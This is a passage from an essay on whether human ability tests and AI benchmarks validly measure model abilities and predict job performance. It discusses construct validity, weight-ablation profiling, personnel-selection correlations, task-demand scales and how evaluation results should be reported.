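The best reply to these objections is that a task can directly sample the performance the tester cares about. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that in a work sample the behaviour tested "may be an end in itself". A typing test is a fair way to choose a typist, whatever goes on in the typist's mind. A speech recognition test likewise measures how well a system transcribes speech, whether or not it processes sound as people do.

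In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general method. They separate claims about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which a tester can only infer. For example, success on Olympiad mathematics is reasonable evidence that a system can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it has human-level mathematical reasoning. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

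The table applies their approach to a high score on matrices. The last row adds the requirement of invariance.

| Claim about the model | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|
| It can solve puzzles of this kind | The items are new to it and cover the full range of such puzzles |
| It can solve other kinds of reasoning puzzle | In models, matrices scores predict success on those puzzles |
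| It has strong fluid reasoning | In models, matrices scores go with other reasoning scores and are separable from knowledge and memorisation |
| Its fluid reasoning equals that of a person with the same score | All of the above, and measurement invariance between people and models |

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same method to GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Experts wrote the questions, so a score is good evidence of how well a model answers questions of that kind, although the test may leave out some topics. The score doesn't yet support a claim about general reasoning, because it is unclear how far the test separates reasoning from specialised knowledge. This approach is more practical than a ban on using human tests for AI, because a test can support a narrow claim even when it doesn't support a broad one.

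The direct-sample reply is fairly convincing for much of the AGI Score, because transcribing noisy speech, doing arithmetic and remembering a user's preferences are useful in themselves. It doesn't work for the four points for Raven's matrices or the one point for card sorting. Hardly anyone needs a machine to complete patterns or sort cards, so those tasks matter only as signs of a wider ability.

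Hendrycks and colleagues also reply that they do not use reasoning tests as a proxy for overall machine intelligence, since reasoning is only one of their ten equally weighted domains. This answers the objection that a high matrices score would stand in for everything else. But it only reduces the problem, because the reasoning domain still uses a few tasks to represent reasoning in general.

Defenders of human tests can also point out that many users want comparisons with people. Chen finds wide demand for such comparisons in decision-making, research and public debate. Demand doesn't make a comparison valid, but most of the demand is for comparisons on particular tasks. Someone who wants to know whether a model can check invoices as well as a bookkeeper can give both the same invoices. Sühr and colleagues warn against extending such a result to other tasks. They cite evidence that the ranking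 of models stays stable across tests only when the models have the same training data, which people and models do not.

Psychologists often fall short of these standards with people too. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. This is a reason not to treat human tests as a gold standard, but it doesn't support using them on machines.

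### Checking the comparison with behaviour

Before choosing a test, researchers should write down what they mean by the ability. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels: a broad idea, an explicit definition, a measuring instrument and the individual measurements. They observe that AI researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. A definition of fluid reasoning would specify, for example, whether reading a picture is part of the ability or a separate skill whose effect on the score should be removed.

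The most direct check is to compare people and models item by item, as in the invented example. With 40 people and 40 unrelated models, all with the same total score, the standard error of the gap between pass rates of 90% and 40% is about 9 percentage points, so this 50-point gap would be easy to detect. Detecting a 10-point gap would take several hundred test-takers in each group, and there may not be that many unrelated models. For a single model, a tester can compare its success rate on each item over repeated sessions with the pass rate of people who have the same total.

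A model's wrong answers can tell us more about how it solves a problem than its right ones. Suppose most people who miss a certain matrices item choose a figure that follows one of its two rules. A model that makes the same mistake has probably found one rule and missed the other. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the seven wrong options, it is probably guessing. But similar errors are only indirect evidence of a similar method, since a model may have learned common human mistakes from its training data.

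Testers alter items to detect memorisation. If people take the altered items too, the results can also show whether the change affects people and models alike. If people's scores fall from 80% to 70% and a model's fall from 80% to 50%, the alteration made the items somewhat harder for everyone, but that doesn't explain the model's extra loss of 20 points. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schröder and others in which subtle changes in the meaning of test items led to significantly different responses from people and language models.

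Researchers can experiment on models in ways that would be impossible with people. They can retest the same model with the answer options reordered, without any practice effect, or give several models identical extra training on a task before comparing them. If this training closes the gap between two models, the gap probably came from unequal preparation.

### Disabling abilities inside a model

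A more ambitious approach is to interfere with the model's workings and see which scores fall. This directly tests whether a change in the ability causes a change in the score, as the stricter definition of validity requires. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Benchmark Profiling* on ten abilities based partly on CHC theory, including induction, deduction, quantitative reasoning and recall of a given text.

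For each ability, they used another model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Ten experts who reviewed a sample matched 92.2% of the questions to the intended ability. Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, mattered for answering those questions. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights to zero, working only in the layers that process each token separately. Doing the same across the whole model damaged it so badly that it wrote incoherent text. Finally, they ran the altered model on ten standard benchmarks and calculated

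impact = (original score − altered score) / (original score − chance score)

An impact of 1 means the model's score falls to chance without the ability, and 0 means it doesn't change. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All three are small models from 2024.

Every benchmark depended on several abilities, and often not mainly on the one its label suggests. GSM8K, the set of school word problems, depended most on long-term knowledge and on understanding how the things in a text are related, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logic, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and modestly on deduction. The AGI definition uses GSM8K for arithmetic and a later version of LogiQA for deduction, so these results give reason to doubt both labels. Two programming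 benchmarks showed the largest impacts overall.

Disabling some abilities raised scores slightly. For example, disabling long-term knowledge raised LogiQA scores by 1 to 2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the model towards plausible but wrong answers. But the test has several hundred questions, so changes this small may be due to chance.

Some of the scores suggest that the method does not isolate abilities very well. The table shows Llama's results on GSM8K and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. The figures in brackets are the impact, calculated from the formula with a chance score of zero.

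| Disabled ability | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% (0.04) | 13.6% (0.24) |
| Recall of a given text | 73.5% (0.05) | 12.0% (0.33) |

Deleting weights to disable "quantitative reasoning" reduced performance on factual questions six times as much, in relative terms, as performance on mathematics problems. The deleted weights are probably used for many other tasks as well. It is less likely that answering factual questions requires a surprising amount of quantitative reasoning.

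The similarity reported between the three models' profiles is also not evidence that they rely on the same abilities. Kim and colleagues measured this similarity for each benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. They found an average of 0.64 and take values above 0.5 as a sign of broad consistency. By their formula, however, pairs of unrelated profiles, each made of ten random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, would have an average similarity of about 0.8.

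A stronger version of the experiment would compare each result with the effect of deleting the same number of weights at random. It would also check that deleting the weights for quantitative reasoning lowers performance on new quantitative questions more than on any others. Even then, researchers would know only which abilities a model needs for a benchmark. They cannot switch off induction in a person, so they would still need the item-by-item comparison to judge whether a matrices score means the same for a model as for a person.

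## Using the results to predict performance

Employers give applicants reasoning tests because people who score well tend to do somewhat better at work, even when the job involves nothing like the test. The strength of this link is the test's predictive validity, usually expressed as a correlation between scores and job performance. People choosing an AI system would similarly like to use its ability scores to predict how well it will do a job.

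### How well ability tests predict job performance

For more than 20 years, the standard figure for the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then found 0.22 in studies from this century, which covered 40,740 people in 153 samples. The last column of the table assumes that scores and performance follow normal distributions. Without a test, the chance in that column would be 50%.

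| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variance in performance | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 review | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| 2022 revision | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

Much of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from a disputed change in how researchers correct for range restriction. An employer can only observe the performance of people it hired. If it hired the best scorers, its employees' scores vary less than the applicants' did, which lowers the correlation, so researchers correct the figure upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that earlier reviews took the size of this correction from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees,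 who had usually been hired for reasons other than their test scores. The range of their scores had probably narrowed much less, so the correction was too large for those studies.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the range of scores also narrows among existing employees, for example when employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong ones. They point to US Employment Service studies, which make up 88% of those behind the new estimate. In an earlier analysis of those data, the spread of employees' scores was only 0.67 times that of the working population. By the standard formula for direct selection on a test, a correlation of 0.31 in such a group corresponds to 0.44 in the working population, or 0.40 among applicants whose scores vary 10% less than the working population's. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A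 longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity*, report that using national norms instead of recent local applicants contributes to overprediction, which is a reason to prefer smaller corrections.

Even a correlation of 0.51 would leave about three-quarters of the variance in performance unexplained. The correlation also varies between settings, and by the 2022 estimates it is below 0.13 in about one in ten. Measures closer to the job predicted performance at least as well as general ability, with correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job.

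### Why the link may not hold for machines

The correlation between reasoning scores and job performance in people comes from applicants who nearly all have other abilities the job requires, such as remembering last week's instructions or recognising a colleague's voice. A model can get the same reasoning score without these abilities.

Ability also predicts performance partly because able people learn a job faster. Ones and Viswesvaran describe cognitive ability as a primary cause of job knowledge. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning but 0 for long-term storage, so without some added form of memory it could not use its reasoning to build knowledge of a workplace.

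Tests designed for humans may rank models in the wrong order. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites work by Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models human questionnaires on attitudes. Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts, but the ranking they gave did not match the models' behaviour in related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Ability tests may rank models more accurately than questionnaires do, but researchers would have to show this in models.

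Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", and say their score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion".

The predictive validity of the AGI Score is unknown. Only GPT-4 and GPT-5 seem to have published scores, and a correlation calculated from two models can only be 1 or −1. It is unclear whether anyone has tested other CHC-based profiles against new tasks or real work. To test predictive validity properly, researchers would need to give many unrelated models both the battery and the same set of work tasks. If the true correlation were 0.31, they would need about 80 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing one model on hundreds of tasks would not help, because its profile is the same for every task, so it cannot explain why the model succeeds at some and fails at others.

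### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Predicting success on a particular task requires information about the task as well as the model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a method that provides both. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would take to do it.

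Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a description and three example tasks for each level. In one puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the ratings they agreed on.

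To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science. This method resembles item response theory, but a question's difficulty comes from a written scale instead of other models' results. Adding enough level-5 questions could lower Llama's average accuracy from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

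| | CHC broad abilities | Scales of Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the list | Correlations between people's test scores | Research on human, animal and artificial intelligence |
| Meaning of a score | Position relative to a reference group | Level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time |
| Working memory and processing speed | Separate abilities | No scale, because the researchers consider them uninformative about AI |
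| Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | No broad ability | A separate scale |
| Images and sound | Visual and auditory processing | Text only in the first version |

The researchers then trained a separate prediction program for each of 15 models. Each program learned from its model's past results which combinations of demands led to failure. They measured accuracy by the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. For comparison, they fine-tuned a language model to make predictions directly from the text of the questions.

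| Questions to predict | Program using the ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The program's predicted probabilities were also more accurate on new benchmarks, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

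This is good evidence that rating a task's demands helps to predict success on unfamiliar questions. It is weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the program uses the task's ratings and not the model's profile. Some of the program's accuracy comes from how unusual, long or easy to guess a question is, and none of these is an ability. Six of the ratings predicted about as well as the full set, so the results do not show that all the scales are needed.

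The method also needs harder questions. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of the existing ones correctly, and predictions of its performance on new benchmarks scored only 0.71, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Ability scores above 5 are partly guesswork, since they come from a curve fitted on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. All the questions came from text benchmarks, so the study does not show that the scales can predict how a model would handle a week of office work.

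### When valid steps do not join up

A buyer might try to predict how well an AI system will do office work in two steps, first inferring an ability from test items and then job performance from that ability. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that good evidence for each step does not automatically support the overall prediction. The conclusion of the first step must match the starting point of the second in system, kind of cases, conditions, outcome and period, and any difference needs its own evidence.

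Suppose an office wants an AI system to answer clients' letters. GPT-5 got full marks under the AGI definition for reading and writing, and for working memory with text. This is reasonable evidence that it can read a document and keep track of its contents during one session. Suppose also that a sound study of office staff finds that people with good reading and working memory handle correspondence well. The same may not be true of GPT-5.

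But the first step is about a model working on text that a tester has supplied, while the second is about people who remember earlier letters. If a client asks on Monday for all invoices in euros, a competent clerk will probably remember on Thursday. GPT-5 can follow that request on Thursday only if the software around it supplies Monday's letter. The high scores are accurate, but the job also requires storage, the ability to retain new information.

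Legal-research companies made a similar unsupported inference when they advertised that drawing on trusted databases kept their tools free of hallucinations. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) later found that two companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Steps in a prediction can also fail to combine even when one begins where the other ends. In an invented example, an office tries two models on its own letters. The model with the higher reading score makes fewer errors, and staff who check the drafts catch 80% of all errors.

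| | Lower-scoring model | Higher-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 draft letters | 20 | 10 |
| Errors left if staff catch 80% from each model | 4 | 2 |
| Share of errors that staff really catch | 95% | 50% |
| Errors really left | 1 | 5 |

The lower-scoring model writes garbled sentences that anyone would notice, while the higher-scoring one writes fluent letters that omit promises the office made earlier. Staff catch 24 of the 30 errors, so the 80% figure is correct. The higher-scoring model does make fewer errors, but its letters are worse after staff check them. To predict this, the office would need a separate catch rate for each model.

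*When benchmark inferences do not compose* accepts that existing theories of validity already allow for such problems, and offers a procedure for finding them. Researchers can also repair a chain of inferences by testing the connections between them. For a single decision, however, testing the whole job is often easier. The office could sample past letters, have the system draft replies, and count the errors left after staff check them.

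The paper gives a hypothetical example of a law firm that accepts defects in up to 3% of its memos. If one memo in a trial of 200 is defective, the result supports using the system, because the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%. If two are defective, the upper limit is 3.11%, and the question remains unresolved. Like a work sample from a job applicant, such a trial supports a decision about one job. It does not show that the ability scores predicted the result or that the system can do other jobs.

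### What a report of results should contain

Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know how closely the test matches the intended job. The table gives examples for the office that wants help with its letters.

| Part of the report | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The score for each ability, with results for individual items where possible | Reading 10 out of 10, storage 0 out of 10 |
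| Harness | The model version, reasoning setting, instructions, tools and memory | No web search and no notes from earlier sessions |
| Date | When the test took place and which changes call for a new one | Retest after any update to the model or its instructions |
| Grader | Who or what marked the answers, by which rules, and how often a second grader agreed | Two managers marked the same 50 letters separately |
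| Human comparison | Who took the test, how many people, and under what conditions | Thirty office staff answered the same letters with access to the files |
| Untested abilities | What the job requires that the test did not cover | Telephone calls |

Results for individual items matter because an average can stay the same while many answers change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was less than 1 percentage point, because gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancelled out. The median size of the changes on individual questions was nearly 7 points. A buyer whose documents contain a lot of irrelevant text would need to know which questions the model started getting wrong.

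Untested abilities should be listed with a blank score. A zero would imply that the system failed, and omitting the ability could suggest that the job does not need it.

Before seeing the results, the buyer should decide how many errors are acceptable, based on how much harm an error would do. A wrong date in a letter may be a nuisance, while a wrong bank account number could lose a client's money. If the developer updates the model, the office can reuse its sample letters and marking rules, but it needs to collect answers from the new version.
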